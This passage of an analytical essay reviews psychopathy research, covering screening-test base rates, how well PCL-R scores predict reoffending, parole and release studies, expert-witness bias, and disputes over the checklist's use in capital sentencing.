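The students who rated the prisoners had a description of psychopathy in front of them. An employer interviewing a cashier has no such description and is making a different decision, so may interpret the same cue differently. The students gave higher psychopathy ratings to men whose smiles reached their eyes, but ten Brinke and colleagues also cite evidence that people usually find such smiles trustworthy and cooperate more with those who show them.

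How trusting judges are also affects their accuracy. In the Los Angeles study, judges who agreed with statements such as "Most people are basically honest" were less accurate about the speakers with the highest scores. In Romania, even the prisoners tended to believe what they heard.

Olderbak and colleagues mention that women shown composite pictures preferred the faces of men low in psychopathy, which is one sign that people might act on appearance. But choosing between two pictures is very different from deciding whom to lend money to, and nobody who rated psychopathy in these studies risked anything on the rating. Parole boards do have something at stake, so their decisions are a better test.

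### What a screening test would do

An employer might test every applicant to avoid relying on impressions. How well this works depends heavily on how rare psychopathy is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants are high in psychopathy. The test has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of them, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of everyone else.

| Hypothetical result | High in psychopathy | Everyone else | Total |
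|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Cleared | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged applicants, or about 7.5%, are high in psychopathy. The test wrongly flags only a tenth of the other applicants, but there are so many of them that the false positives far outnumber the correct results. In a prison where a quarter of the inmates were high in psychopathy, about 73% of those flagged by the same test would be high in psychopathy. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.2% for half of the flagged job applicants to be high in psychopathy.

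An employer with plenty of applicants might still find the test worth using. Hiring only people the test cleared would cut the share who are high in psychopathy from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 450, but 990 people would be rejected for a trait they don't have. Adding a second test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, and rejecting only people flagged by both would raise the proportion of correct flags to 39%. It would also miss 36 of the 100 people high in psychopathy. Two questionnaires would probably do worse, since an applicant who fakes one can fake the other.

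Real questionnaires are much worse than this imaginary test. Rassin, de Roos and van Dongen (2024), in *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)*, asked 751 volunteers how many of 20 number puzzles they had solved, with a chance of €10 for the best performers. Seven of the puzzles had no solution, so the researchers classed the 74 people who claimed more than 13 as liars. A missing conscience ought to matter most when nobody is checking, as was the case here. Yet the liars scored only about half a standard deviation higher on psychopathy, while the imaginary test would need a gap of about two standard deviations.

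Rassin and colleagues concluded that no cut-off score would be useful, because the liars' and truth-tellers' scores overlapped too much. They saw more promise in likelihood ratios, which compare how common a score is in the two groups. A psychopathy score of 27 to 31 out of 35 was about six times as common among liars (5.4%) as among truth-tellers (0.9%). But there were far more truth-tellers than liars, so roughly six truth-tellers and four liars scored in that range. An employer who rejected all of them would have turned away more honest people than liars and still hired 70 of the 74 liars.

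That study at least measured dishonesty directly. A psychopathy test measures it less directly, since many people with high scores will never steal from an employer and many thieves have ordinary consciences. A high score might justify checking references more carefully, but it is a poor reason to reject an applicant. An employer can count the cash every month without knowing who would feel guilty about stealing, and this also catches dishonest employees whom the test would have cleared.

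## Follow-up of released prisoners: why past behaviour predicts reoffending better than lack of feeling

Prison services can learn a good deal about what released prisoners go on to do because many new offences are recorded, whereas employers seldom learn whether the applicants they rejected would have stolen from them. Following released prisoners therefore directly tests how people high in psychopathic traits behave when they have rules to follow and a lot to lose by breaking them.

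In the usual study, a rater scores prisoners on the PCL-R before their release. Months or years later, researchers search official records for recidivism, meaning new charges, new convictions or returns to custody, and compare the scores of those who reoffended with those who did not. The rating comes first, so the rater cannot adjust it to fit the outcome. But the study covers only people whom somebody chose to release, and it counts only recorded offences.

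In 1996 the Canadian psychologist Ralph Serin reported on 81 men he had followed for an average of 30 months. Of those with low PCL-R scores, 40% reoffended or returned to prison, compared with 51% of the middle group and 85% of the high scorers. For violent offences the figures were 0%, 7% and 25%. The differences are large, but the percentages imply that the high group contained only 20 men and that only eight men in the whole study committed a new violent offence. Serin also found that Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective traits, predicted violence better than Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial ones. Later research has mostly contradicted this, and with so few violent offenders the result could easily have been due to chance.

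### How much a score reveals about one prisoner

Larger meta-analyses give smaller differences. *A Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Relating the Hare Measures of Psychopathy to Antisocial Conduct* (Leistico, Salekin and colleagues, 2007) combined 95 studies with 15,826 people. The studies measured either reoffending after release or breaking an institution's rules. The meta-analysis left out studies that looked only at past crimes, because the checklist already counts those. People who broke the law or the rules had scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the others (a difference that statisticians call *d*), so their average score was higher than the scores of 71% of those who didn't.

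In an umbrella review, Gillespie and colleagues combined 17 results from 10 earlier meta-analyses, covering about 77,000 people. They found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and "dangerousness", equivalent to a *d* of 0.59.

A more intuitive way to express this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the conversion is

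AUC = Φ(*d*/√2) = Φ(0.59/1.41) ≈ 0.66

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. So if we took 100 pairs of prisoners, one of each pair a reoffender, the reoffender would have the higher score in about 66 pairs and the lower score in about 34.

A parole officer assesses one man at a time rather than comparing two. Suppose that half of all released prisoners reoffend. With a *d* of 0.59, about 62% of the half with higher psychopathy scores would reoffend, compared with 38% of the other half. If only one in five commits a violent offence, the figures would be about 27% and 13%. The higher-scoring men would be about twice as likely to commit a violent offence, but nearly three-quarters of them would not.

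Even this estimate is probably too high for prisoners. Gillespie and colleagues defined dangerousness broadly, so their outcomes included self-reported aggression and aggression in laboratory tasks. The correlation was 0.335 when a questionnaire measured psychopathy and 0.210 when a clinician rated it. The questionnaire correlation may be higher because people who admit to callousness are also more willing to admit to fighting. The clinician-rated correlation is closer to the prisoner's situation and corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62.

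For comparison, Gillespie and colleagues cite correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 for criminal history and similar facts about a person's past, and 0.30 to 0.40 for tools designed to assess risk. On these figures, a PCL-R rating, which takes hours, predicts reoffending about as well as a list of previous convictions.

### Where the prediction comes from

The psychologist Glenn Walters pooled prospective studies in 2003 and examined the two factors separately. Leistico and colleagues did the same with 54 of their studies. Both found that Factor 2 predicted better than Factor 1.

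These comparisons make Factor 1 look more useful than it is, because callous people also tend to be impulsive. As correlations, Leistico and colleagues' results are about 0.19 for Factor 1 and 0.29 for Factor 2. They took the correlation between the factors to be 0.5. The contribution of each factor with the other held constant is then roughly:

- Factor 1: (0.19 − 0.5 × 0.29)/(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.06
- Factor 2: (0.29 − 0.5 × 0.19)/(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.26

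Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2010), in *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact with antisocial behavior*, estimated these separate contributions directly from 32 results covering 10,555 people. Their estimates for violence were close to those from the rough calculation. The table gives each difference as *d*, with the equivalent AUC in brackets.

| Synthesis | Outcome | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
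|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, 2003 | Any reoffending | 0.30 (0.58) | 0.68 (0.68) |
| Walters, 2003 | Violent reoffending | 0.37 (0.60) | 0.54 (0.65) |
| Leistico and colleagues | Reoffending or breaking institutional rules | 0.38 (0.61) | 0.60 (0.66) |
| Kennealy and colleagues | Violence, with the other factor held constant | 0.11 (0.53) | 0.40 (0.61) |

The gap between the two factors may be smaller than it appears. Of the 12 most rigorous studies in Walters's analysis, four measured violent reoffending in the community, and in those four the correlation was only slightly higher for Factor 2 (0.17) than for Factor 1 (0.13).

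Kennealy and colleagues also tested whether each factor increases the risk from the other, and estimated the interaction at 0.00. There were reasons to expect an interaction. Guilt or sympathy might stop many people from acting on violent impulses, in which case callousness should add a lot of risk in an impulsive man but little in a calm one. The earlier model of incentives implied something similar, since guilt restrained an impatient person facing a distant penalty. Robert Hare and Craig Neumann had also argued that the two sets of traits are more informative together than the sum of their parts.

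This result counts against the view that guilt is the main restraint on impulsive people. It could mean that guilt does little to restrain violence among people who have already been to prison, or that Factor 1 scores are a poor measure of guilt, which the laboratory evidence gives some reason to suspect. Assault also differs from breaking a promise, because someone who lashes out in a fight may have had no time to feel anything about the consequences.

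### The affective facet on its own

Factor 1 includes charm and lying as well as lack of remorse, so the four facets give a more direct test of missing feeling. *Incremental validity of the Psychopathy Checklist facet scores* (Walters, Knight and colleagues, 2008) used six samples of released people to measure how much facets add to predictions of reoffending that already include other facets. Adding the antisocial facet improved predictions based on the other three, which added little to predictions based on the antisocial facet.

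The longest follow-up had a similar result. *Short- and long-term recidivism prediction of the PCL-R* (2015) tracked 273 Canadian federal inmates for an average of 24 years after their release. The lifestyle and antisocial facets predicted general and non-violent reoffending over 3, 5, 10 and 20 years, mostly weakly, and predicted violence over the shorter periods. The interpersonal and affective facets did not predict reoffending. However, the raters interviewed no one and relied on archived files, which are much more informative about a man's convictions than about his feelings.

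*Psychopathic Predators?* (Camp, Skeem and colleagues, 2013) reports a stronger test, which measured psychopathy with both the PCL-R and the PPI questionnaire. The study covered 158 men from prisons in Nevada and recorded three kinds of violence: serious violence in the next 90 days, most of it in prison; disciplinary reports for aggression over a year; and arrests for violence in the year after release. One of the 21 tests of PCL-R scores was significant, about what chance alone would produce.

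The PPI did better. Its total score had an AUC of 0.81 for serious violence, and most of its predictive power came from its scale for impulsive and antisocial traits. Its Coldheartedness scale, which measures a lack of social feelings such as guilt and empathy, had AUCs of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.44 for the three outcomes, so it predicted them about as well as guessing would.

This is the most direct evidence available on lack of feeling and later violence, but the study was small. Only 14 men committed serious violence in the 90 days, and only 10 of the 47 men in the release analysis were arrested for violence. The PCL-R's lifestyle and antisocial items also correlated poorly with one another in this sample, which may be why they predicted less well than usual. One of the researchers, Scott Lilienfeld, had helped develop the PPI and earned royalties from it.

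*Predicting Institutional Violence* (Schmid, García-López and colleagues, 2025) reported an AUC of 0.74 for the PCL-R among 114 men in a Mexico City prison, about as good as purpose-built risk tools had achieved with the same men. Factor 2 alone also had an AUC of 0.74, while Factor 1 had an AUC of 0.58. When all four facets were in the same analysis, men with higher affective scores were, if anything, slightly less violent, though this could have been chance. The study measured violence inside the prison over three months, rather than reoffending after release, and none of the violence caused serious injury. The average PCL-R score was 14 and only one man scored above 30, so the result concerns differences among men with mostly low or moderate scores.

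Schmid and colleagues also describe a study of 153 men released from prison in Argentina, which is closer to the usual design. The table compares the facets' AUCs in these three samples.

| Sample and outcome | Interpersonal | Affective | Lifestyle | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada: serious violence, 90 days | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Nevada: disciplinary reports for aggression, 1 year | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
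| Nevada: arrest for violence, 1 year after release | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Argentina: any reoffending, about 3.5 years | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Argentina: violent reoffending, about 3.5 years | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Mexico City: violence in prison, 3 months | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The affective facet never gets above 0.57. It did better in *Juvenile Psychopathy and Community Treatment Response in Youth Adjudicated for Sexual Offenses*, which followed about 100 young people for nearly 12 years. There it predicted reoffending of any kind with an AUC of 0.64, but the lifestyle and antisocial facets were better predictors. Callousness might be more informative in adolescents, who have had less time to build up a record. But *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of personality and criminal thinking, cites a meta-analysis in which impulsivity was more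 strongly linked to juvenile delinquency than callous-unemotional traits were.

### Why lack of feeling adds so little

Part of the explanation applies to everyone, psychopathic or not. Psychologists have a rule of thumb, which they credit to Paul Meehl, that the best predictor of what people will do is what they have done before. A criminal record reflects a man's temperament, but also his drug use, friends, income and neighbourhood, all of which he may return to on release. A rating of his remorse covers only one of the things that might lead him to offend. The PCL-R predicts reoffending partly because its score counts past conduct, which is the criterion contamination described earlier.

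That can't be the whole explanation, because the PPI has no direct questions about crime and its impulsive scale still predicted violence in Nevada. Impulsivity seems to matter in its own right. Camp and colleagues asked the men about the three most serious fights of their lives and classed 59% of the incidents as clearly reactive (a response to a threat, an insult or some other provocation) and only 13% as clearly instrumental (committed for money, drugs or some other gain). If most violence is a reaction to provocation, self-control is likely to prevent more of it than remorse felt afterwards.

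The findings on age also fit this explanation. In the 24-year follow-up, people who were older at release reoffended less, whether their PCL-R scores were high or low. Age still predicted every kind of reoffending after the researchers adjusted for those scores. People may become less impulsive as they get older, though they also become less fit and may have more to lose. These explanations are more plausible than the idea that men who had never felt guilt began to feel it at 45.

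Another possibility is that callousness does affect reoffending, but prisoners differ too little in it for the effect to show. The PCL-R scores give this only limited support. The New Mexico prisoners described earlier averaged under half of the available affective points but over 70% of the antisocial ones, so if either facet left too little room for prisoners to differ, it was the antisocial one.

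Evidence from outside prison gives more support to the idea that lack of feeling is linked to violence. In *Psychopathy Traits and Violent Assault Among Men*, Reidy, Lilienfeld and colleagues surveyed 600 American men online, 106 of whom said they had been arrested for something other than drink-driving. The men completed a psychopathy questionnaire and reported how often they had fought, attacked someone, used a weapon or caused an injury. Among those never arrested, callousness was the only facet consistently linked to all four kinds of violence, and the antisocial facet was linked to none. Among those who had been arrested, the antisocial facet was the most consistent predictor, and callousness was linked only to causing injury.

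So the prison findings may not apply to everyone else, which matters for a study of trust because most borrowers and employees have never been arrested. But the men in this survey described their personalities and their past violence at the same sitting, rather than being followed over time, and a man who has hurt people may come to describe himself as callous because of it. Serious assaults are also rare among men with no arrests, so a few individuals could have strongly influenced the results.

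Official records may also miss the people most relevant to this question, those who are callous and good at avoiding arrest. Suppose two men each commit ten offences after release. The police catch the first man for one offence in five and the second, who plans carefully, for one in fifty. The first man has an 89% chance of appearing in the records as a reoffender, and the second has an 18% chance. If the careful man is also the callous one, a follow-up study will underestimate how often callous people reoffend. The records also leave out harm that breaks no law, such as some ways of cheating business partners.

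Nobody knows how often this happens, but research only partly supports the picture of a cold, calculating offender. In Nevada the researchers measured serious violence through interviews with the men as well as records, and the affective facet still predicted it poorly. That facet also barely correlated with whether a man's past violence had been instrumental (0.07, against 0.23 for the antisocial facet). *A meta-analysis exploring the relationship between psychopathy and instrumental versus reactive violence* pooled 53 studies and found some evidence that the interpersonal facet, which covers charm, lying and manipulation, was more important for instrumental violence. None of these studies measured fraud or broken contracts, where a careful exploiter would have more to gain.

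Finally, adjusting for past conduct may remove part of the effect that researchers are looking for. Suppose a boy starts stealing at 10, assaults someone at 15 and goes to prison at 20, partly because he feels little guilt. Holding his record constant leaves out this influence, so a researcher may find that callousness adds nothing to the prediction of reoffending.

Long-term studies of children could show whether this happens, but their results conflict. Gillespie and colleagues cite research in which children with psychopathic traits went on to more severe and persistent antisocial behaviour than other children with equally bad conduct problems. They also cite work by Jelle Sijtsema, Carlo Garofalo and others suggesting that the influence runs mostly from antisocial behaviour to psychopathic traits. The prison studies are good evidence about what helps predict an adult's next offence, but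 much weaker evidence about what made him an offender.

### Does antisocial conduct belong in psychopathy?

This argument about causes underlies the dispute over whether the checklist should count criminal behaviour. In 2001, David Cooke and Christine Michie proposed that only 13 of the 20 items measure psychopathy, and the items they dropped were mostly about antisocial behaviour. Cooke and Jennifer Skeem later argued that criminal behaviour may be a consequence of psychopathy but is not part of the disorder. They also complained that researchers had come to treat the PCL-R as psychopathy itself rather than as one way of measuring it.

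Their paper took years to appear, reportedly because lawyers representing Hare threatened to sue for libel (Jarrett, 2010, *What's this psychopathy hoo-ha all about?*).

Hare and Neumann replied that Skeem and Cooke had misrepresented them. They wrote that they regarded antisociality as part of psychopathy but did not regard criminality as essential to it. By antisociality they meant a much broader tendency to violate rules and other people's rights, which need not lead to a conviction. In an earlier exchange with Cooke's group, they had cited evidence that callous-unemotional traits and antisocial tendencies share some genetic causes, and that antisocial tendencies in young people are linked to how stable their psychopathic traits are over time. They also pointed out that antisocial behaviour plays an important part in Cleckley's own case histories.

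The genetic evidence is a reasonable argument for studying lack of feeling and antisocial behaviour together, but it doesn't establish that they are one thing. Height and weight also share genetic causes, and doctors still measure them separately. Hare and Neumann's distinction between antisociality and crime is clearer in theory than in the checklist, where juvenile delinquency and revocation of conditional release both depend on what the authorities did.

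Whether antisocial conduct belongs in the definition of psychopathy makes little difference to the question of trust. Psychopathy predicts reoffending moderately well when such conduct is included, mainly because of that part, and less well when it is left out. In both cases, knowing how little remorse a prisoner feels adds little to knowing what he has done.

### Larsen's claim that psychopaths are no more dangerous

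Larsen goes further than Skeem and Cooke, writing that people diagnosed with psychopathy "are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders" and do not reliably lack impulse control. He had reached a similarly negative conclusion in a review of decades of Canadian research, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Revisiting 'The Psychopath Test'*.

Gillespie and colleagues wrote their umbrella review partly in response to an earlier paper by Larsen, and concluded that psychopathy is among the strongest predictors of dangerousness in the study of mental disorder. They rated 21 of the 33 reviews they found as low quality, but only three of the 17 results in their main analysis came from low-quality reviews, and leaving those three out hardly changed the correlation. They could not compare the two factors because too few reviews reported them separately.

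Whether the difference is "meaningful" depends partly on how it is used. If one released prisoner in five commits a violent offence, as before, the lower correlation of 0.21, from clinicians' ratings, implies that about 25% of the men in the upper half for psychopathy would commit one, against 15% of those in the lower half. That difference would be useful to a prison service deciding where to send its probation officers. A court deciding whether one man is dangerous should give it much less weight, because three-quarters of the men in the upper half would not be violent. Larsen is therefore right to object when experts tell a court that a high score shows that a man is a predator, but the pooled results do not support his claim that high scorers are no more violent than other offenders.

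His comparison is also with other offenders, who are already a fairly violent group. The contrast with the general public is much larger. Reidy and colleagues cite an estimate by Coid and Yang (2011) that 0.7% of people in the community met a cut-off for psychopathy and that 17.5% of the violence over five years was attributable to psychopathy. Because so few people met the cut-off, the estimate probably depends on a small number of individuals, and the screening checklist that identified them also counts past antisocial behaviour.

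Larsen has a better case on what the diagnosis adds. A court is supposed to learn from it that a prisoner lacks the feelings that restrain other people, which a criminal record does not show. In the follow-up studies, the part of the score that measures this lack of feeling predicts reoffending least. Someone who knows a prisoner's age, convictions and behaviour on earlier releases probably already has most of the useful information.

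## Records of parole and court decisions

Parole boards usually know a prisoner's age, convictions and conduct on earlier releases. They may also meet the prisoner, who has good reason to look sorry. If a convincing manner can outweigh a bad record, we would expect boards to release psychopathic prisoners more often than their records justify.

### The Canadian parole study

Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the correctional files of 310 men in Canada's federal prisons. They coded each man's offences and his complete history of conditional release, which lets a prisoner serve part of his sentence under supervision outside. Ninety of the men were psychopathic, according to *Early release too easy for psychopaths* (Spears, 2010), a newspaper report on the study. The psychopathic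 men had committed more offences than the others, both violent and non-violent, yet they were about 2.5 times as likely to be granted release when they applied. The ratio was 2.43 among sex offenders and 2.79 among the rest.

A ratio of 2.5 can compare either chances or odds. Suppose boards released 30% of the non-psychopathic men. They would then have released 75% of the psychopathic men if the ratio compares chances, but 52% if it compares odds. The ratio alone does not show which figure is closer to the truth.

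Porter and colleagues expected the psychopathic men to do badly after release, and they describe the group's recidivism rate as high. An earlier study, *Investigation of the criminal and conditional release profiles of Canadian federal offenders* (Porter, Birt and Boer, 2001), followed the criminal careers of 317 men, 93 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Some men may be in both studies, because the samples are very similar in size and make-up. High scorers failed on release faster than low scorers throughout adulthood. Low scorers did better on release as they got older, while high scorers did worse. The result for high scorers conflicts with the 24-year Canadian follow-up, in which older men reoffended less whatever their scores.

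Porter and colleagues predicted in their 2009 study that psychopathic men would win release by "putting on a good show". The figures came out as expected, and they concluded that these men were very good at persuading parole boards. Making the prediction in advance gives their explanation some support, but nobody in the study watched a hearing, and the files recorded the boards' decisions without the reasons for them. Porter told Spears that boards also rely on therapy reports and case reports, so psychopathic prisoners were "probably putting on a good show for everyone." That may be right, but the supposed persuasion would then have happened over years of contact with staff, where it is even harder to check than in a hearing.

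The makeup of the sample could also explain at least part of the ratio, even if charm played no role. Spears reports that the men were in prison, and a prison population leaves out those who won parole and stayed out of trouble. Suppose a board releases 100 of 200 high scorers and 100 of 200 low scorers, and that they come back at the rates Serin reported, 85% and 40%. The prison now holds 185 high scorers, 46% of whom have a release on file, and 140 low scorers, 29% of whom do. High scorers look 1.6 times as likely to have won release (2.1 times, in odds), although the board released both groups at the same rate. How far this applies to the Canadian men depends on whether releases from earlier sentences counted. They probably did, since the researchers coded complete release histories.

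The checklist's scoring also has a slight effect in the same direction, because it gives up to two points for revocation of conditional release, and only men who have been granted release can have it revoked.

In their 2001 study, Porter, Birt and Boer also found that the share of psychopathic men's charges ending in conviction did not fall as the men got older. It should have fallen if they had learned to manipulate the legal system, so this is some evidence against the idea that psychopaths are master manipulators.

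### The Massachusetts release study

Krstic, Harris and Knight (2021), in *Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, examined decisions about whether to select each of 207 men for gradual release from the Massachusetts Treatment Center, an institution for sex offenders. Factor 1 scores, which cover charm and callousness, were unrelated to the decisions, though men with higher scores should have done better if charm helps. To the researchers' surprise, men with higher Factor 2 scores, which cover impulsive and antisocial traits, were more likely to be selected.

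The two factors also interacted, meaning that the effect of each depended on the level of the other. A statistical model with an interaction has this form:

log-odds of release = a + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + b₃F₁F₂

Here F₁ and F₂ are a man's scores on the two factors, measured in standard deviations from the average. In Massachusetts b₂ was positive and b₃ negative. Raising F₂ by one changes the log-odds of release by b₂ + b₃F₁, so a higher Factor 2 score improves the odds less as Factor 1 rises. With the invented values b₁ = 0, b₂ = 0.5 and b₃ = −0.3, a man one standard deviation above average on Factor 2 has about 1.6 times the average man's odds of release if his Factor 1 score is average, but only 1.2 times if that score is also one standard deviation above average.

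So among the men with the most antisocial histories, the charming and remorseless ones were less likely to be released. The charm theory predicts that these men would gain the most from a hearing, because they have the most to hide and are supposedly the best at hiding it.

### Can both studies be right?

The Canadian and Massachusetts results conflict less than they seem to. Porter and colleagues grouped men by their overall PCL-R ratings, which combine the two factors, so the Canadian advantage may also have come from Factor 2. The selection effect described above would work mainly through Factor 2, since it better predicts a return to prison and contains the item on revoked release. But this doesn't fully reconcile the results. A total of 30 requires at least 6 Factor 1 points, and most high scorers have many more. In Massachusetts, men high on both factors lost some or all of the advantage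 that went with Factor 2.

The kind of offender explains less than one might expect, because the Canadian ratio was nearly as large among sex offenders as among other men. But men with child victims were over-represented in Massachusetts. A board there might have seen a man with a long and varied record as less sexually dangerous than one who had offended only against children, which would favour high scorers on Factor 2. Staff at a treatment centre may also know the men for years, and over that time a manner that persuades strangers for an hour could become less convincing or start to look like a symptom.

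Giving Factor 1 no weight may not have made the Massachusetts decisions any worse. Psychopathy did not predict reoffending in this sample, possibly because the sample included many men with child victims. The Static-99, a short list of facts such as age and past sexual offences, did predict new sexual offences. Vitacco, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Psychopathy and Conditional Release*, treat a psychopathy score as one consideration among many in American release decisions, which seems about right on this evidence.

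Neither study shows that a board trusted a man because he seemed sorry. To test whether this happens, researchers could ask board members to decide from the file, then again after meeting the prisoner. If charm matters, more decisions should change in favour of men with high Factor 1 scores than in favour of men with low scores.

### One defendant, two scores

Expert witnesses may tell a court how much conscience a person has. In 2001, a Texas jury heard two experts at the sentencing of Quintin Jones, who had killed his great-aunt with a baseball bat during a robbery. One gave him a PCL-R score of 31 and told the jurors that a psychopath has little or no conscience. The other gave him a score of 9.5. In an affidavit appended to Jones's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2021), the psychologist John Edens put the first score at about the 88th percentile for male prisoners and the second between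 the 8th and 9th. The jury found that Jones would be a continuing threat to society, and the court sentenced him to death.

An unusually bad disagreement would prove little, but studies of court cases have found that experts often disagree. Researchers measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. DeMatteo, Hart and colleagues (2020), in their *Statement of Concerned Experts* on the PCL-R, collected these figures:

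| Source of the ratings | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| PCL-R manual, male offenders | 0.86 |
| 102 Canadian criminal cases | 0.59 |
| 29 US cases on confining "sexually violent predators" | 0.58 |
| 23 Texas cases of the same kind, with opposing experts | 0.39 |

In 14 of the 23 Texas cases, the two experts' scores differed by more than six points, and each time the expert for the side that wanted the man confined gave the higher score. By the manual's margin of error, gaps that large should occur in under 5% of cases. In the 29 US cases, experts for the state reported scores of 30 or more almost half the time, and experts for the defence less than a tenth of the time.

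Court records cannot prove that being hired by one side changed the experts' scores. A shrewd lawyer picks an expert who already tends to score high or low, and cases in which the experts agree may never reach trial.

### Scores that follow the fee

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, randomly assigned 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to the defense or the prosecution, so that lawyers could not choose their experts. Each expert first spent 10 to 15 minutes with an attorney who claimed to lead either a public defender service or a prosecution unit. The experts thought the consultation was real. The researchers then paid them to score the same offenders from the same files.

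The four cases ranged from low to high risk. In three of them, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave significantly higher PCL-R scores, by 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports a difference of about three points and says that in nearly a third of all possible pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the man more than six points higher.

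Experts on the same side also disagreed with one another. If a gap of three points equals roughly 0.7 standard deviations, the standard deviation among experts scoring the same file for the same side was about four points. Two such experts would differ by more than six points about three times in ten. Large disagreements would therefore have been common without any partisanship, but hiring by opposing sides made most of them run in the same direction.

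The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, which leaves less to judgement. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* attributes the difference to the PCL-R's reliance on clinical inference, especially for Factor 1. A 2017 report by Blais, Forth and Hare supports this. It covered 280 people who had scored practice cases after taking Hare's training programme. According to Edens, they agreed poorly on personality items such as lack of remorse, and the report concluded that their agreement fell short of the standard recommended for criminal cases. Trained raters therefore agree least on the items meant to identify people without guilt, and those items also add least to predictions of reoffending.

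The experiment bears more directly on trust, because the court has to trust the experts too. There is no reason to think that these 108 professionals were unable to feel guilt, and they had ethical codes to follow and reputations to protect. Yet a short meeting and a fee were enough to shift the scores they gave. Murrie remarked, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively, and guilt can't correct a bias that a person doesn't notice. The more structured test limited the bias better than the experts' good intentions did.

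### The dispute over capital sentencing

In some American states, a jury choosing between death and life imprisonment considers whether the defendant will be violent in the future. The alternative to execution is usually life in prison, so the relevant risk is serious violence inside a high-security institution. Prosecutors have used PCL-R scores as evidence on this point.

A 2020 statement by 13 forensic specialists, including DeMatteo, Edens, Murrie and Boccaccini, argued against using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised to predict serious prison violence in capital sentencing, partly because of its limited reliability. If one evaluator scores a man at 30, another evaluator's score would fall between 19 and 36 in 95% of cases, and that range assumes better agreement than courts usually get.

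The rest of the statement concerned prediction. It relied heavily on a 2005 meta-analysis in which PCL scores correlated at 0.17 with physical violence in institutions. If one prisoner in 20 were physically violent, a correlation that size would imply a rate of about 8% in the higher-scoring half and 2% in the lower half, so more than nine in ten of the higher scorers would not be violent. The statement added that the link is weaker still in American prisons, and that murderers under a death sentence rarely commit serious violence there. It said that a link had previously been unproven, but that the evidence now amounted to "proof of absence".

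Evidence of psychopathy can influence a jury even though it predicts behavior only weakly. In one of Edens's experiments, 60% of mock jurors supported execution when an expert described the defendant as psychopathic, compared with 38% when the expert found no mental disorder. The label may matter less when jurors already know that a defendant is remorseless and manipulative, since they tend to conclude on their own that he is a psychopath.

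Hare was among those who replied. Olver, Stockdale and colleagues first questioned the statement's data and presented new analyses, including one that pooled earlier meta-analyses. DeMatteo and colleagues answered in *Death Is Different* (2020). In *The PCL–R and capital sentencing*, Hare, Olver and colleagues (2020) maintained that the evidence did not support the statement. They also pointed to its wording, that the PCL-R failed to predict serious violence "with a high degree of accuracy and precision".

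The phrase "proof of absence", which is close to the centre of the disagreement, goes too far if it means that there is no relationship at all. In the Mexico City prison described earlier, the PCL-R predicted violence fairly well, though none of that violence caused serious injury. But a test can correlate with prison violence across hundreds of men and still be far too imprecise to justify killing one of them. On the narrower question of what to tell a capital jury, the statement is more convincing, and Hare's own 2003 manual supports it. The manual says that the PCL-R, used properly, provides a reliable and valid assessment of psychopathy, and adds that "Strictly speaking, that is all it does".

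### Since the statement

The statement has no legal force. Jones's lawyers argued in 2021 that his death sentence rested on false and misleading science, but on 12 May the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals dismissed their application without considering the merits. Texas executed him a week later. When DeMatteo and colleagues wrote, the three states that required capital juries to consider future danger were Oregon, Texas and Virginia. Virginia abolished the death penalty in 2021.

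Professional guidance has changed more than the law has. The Palo Alto University article, for example, treats poor agreement in real cases as something evaluators must train for, and warns them about bias toward the side that hires them.

Results from Hare's own training programme suggest that training evaluators may not be enough. Replacing partisan experts with a single neutral one would not be enough either, because Edens cites an estimate that over 30% of the variation in scores in contested cases comes from who does the scoring, whichever side employs them. Averaging several independent ratings would help more. If a single rating has a reliability of r, the average of n ratings has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). At the reliability of 0.6 typical of court cases, it would take four evaluators to match the 0.86 that the manual reports for one.

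## Treatment studies with offenders and with callous-unemotional children

Parole boards rely partly on reports from therapy, so a prisoner's behaviour in treatment can affect whether he goes free. That is reasonable if treatment can improve people's behaviour and good behaviour in the programme is a sign that it has worked. Many clinicians have doubted both for people high in psychopathic traits. They argue that someone who lies easily and feels little for others can't form an honest working relationship with a therapist. The best-known evidence for this pessimism comes from a hospital in Canada.

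### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge was the maximum-security division of a mental hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. Until the 1960s its staff mostly kept patients locked up and sedated, according to Justice Morgan's judgment in *Barker v. Barker* (2020). A new superintendent wanted to prepare them for release, and in 1965 he hired the psychiatrist Elliott Barker to set up a therapeutic community, in which patients share in decisions and take responsibility for one another's recovery. Barker and the superintendent chose this approach partly because they lacked the resources for ordinary psychotherapy.

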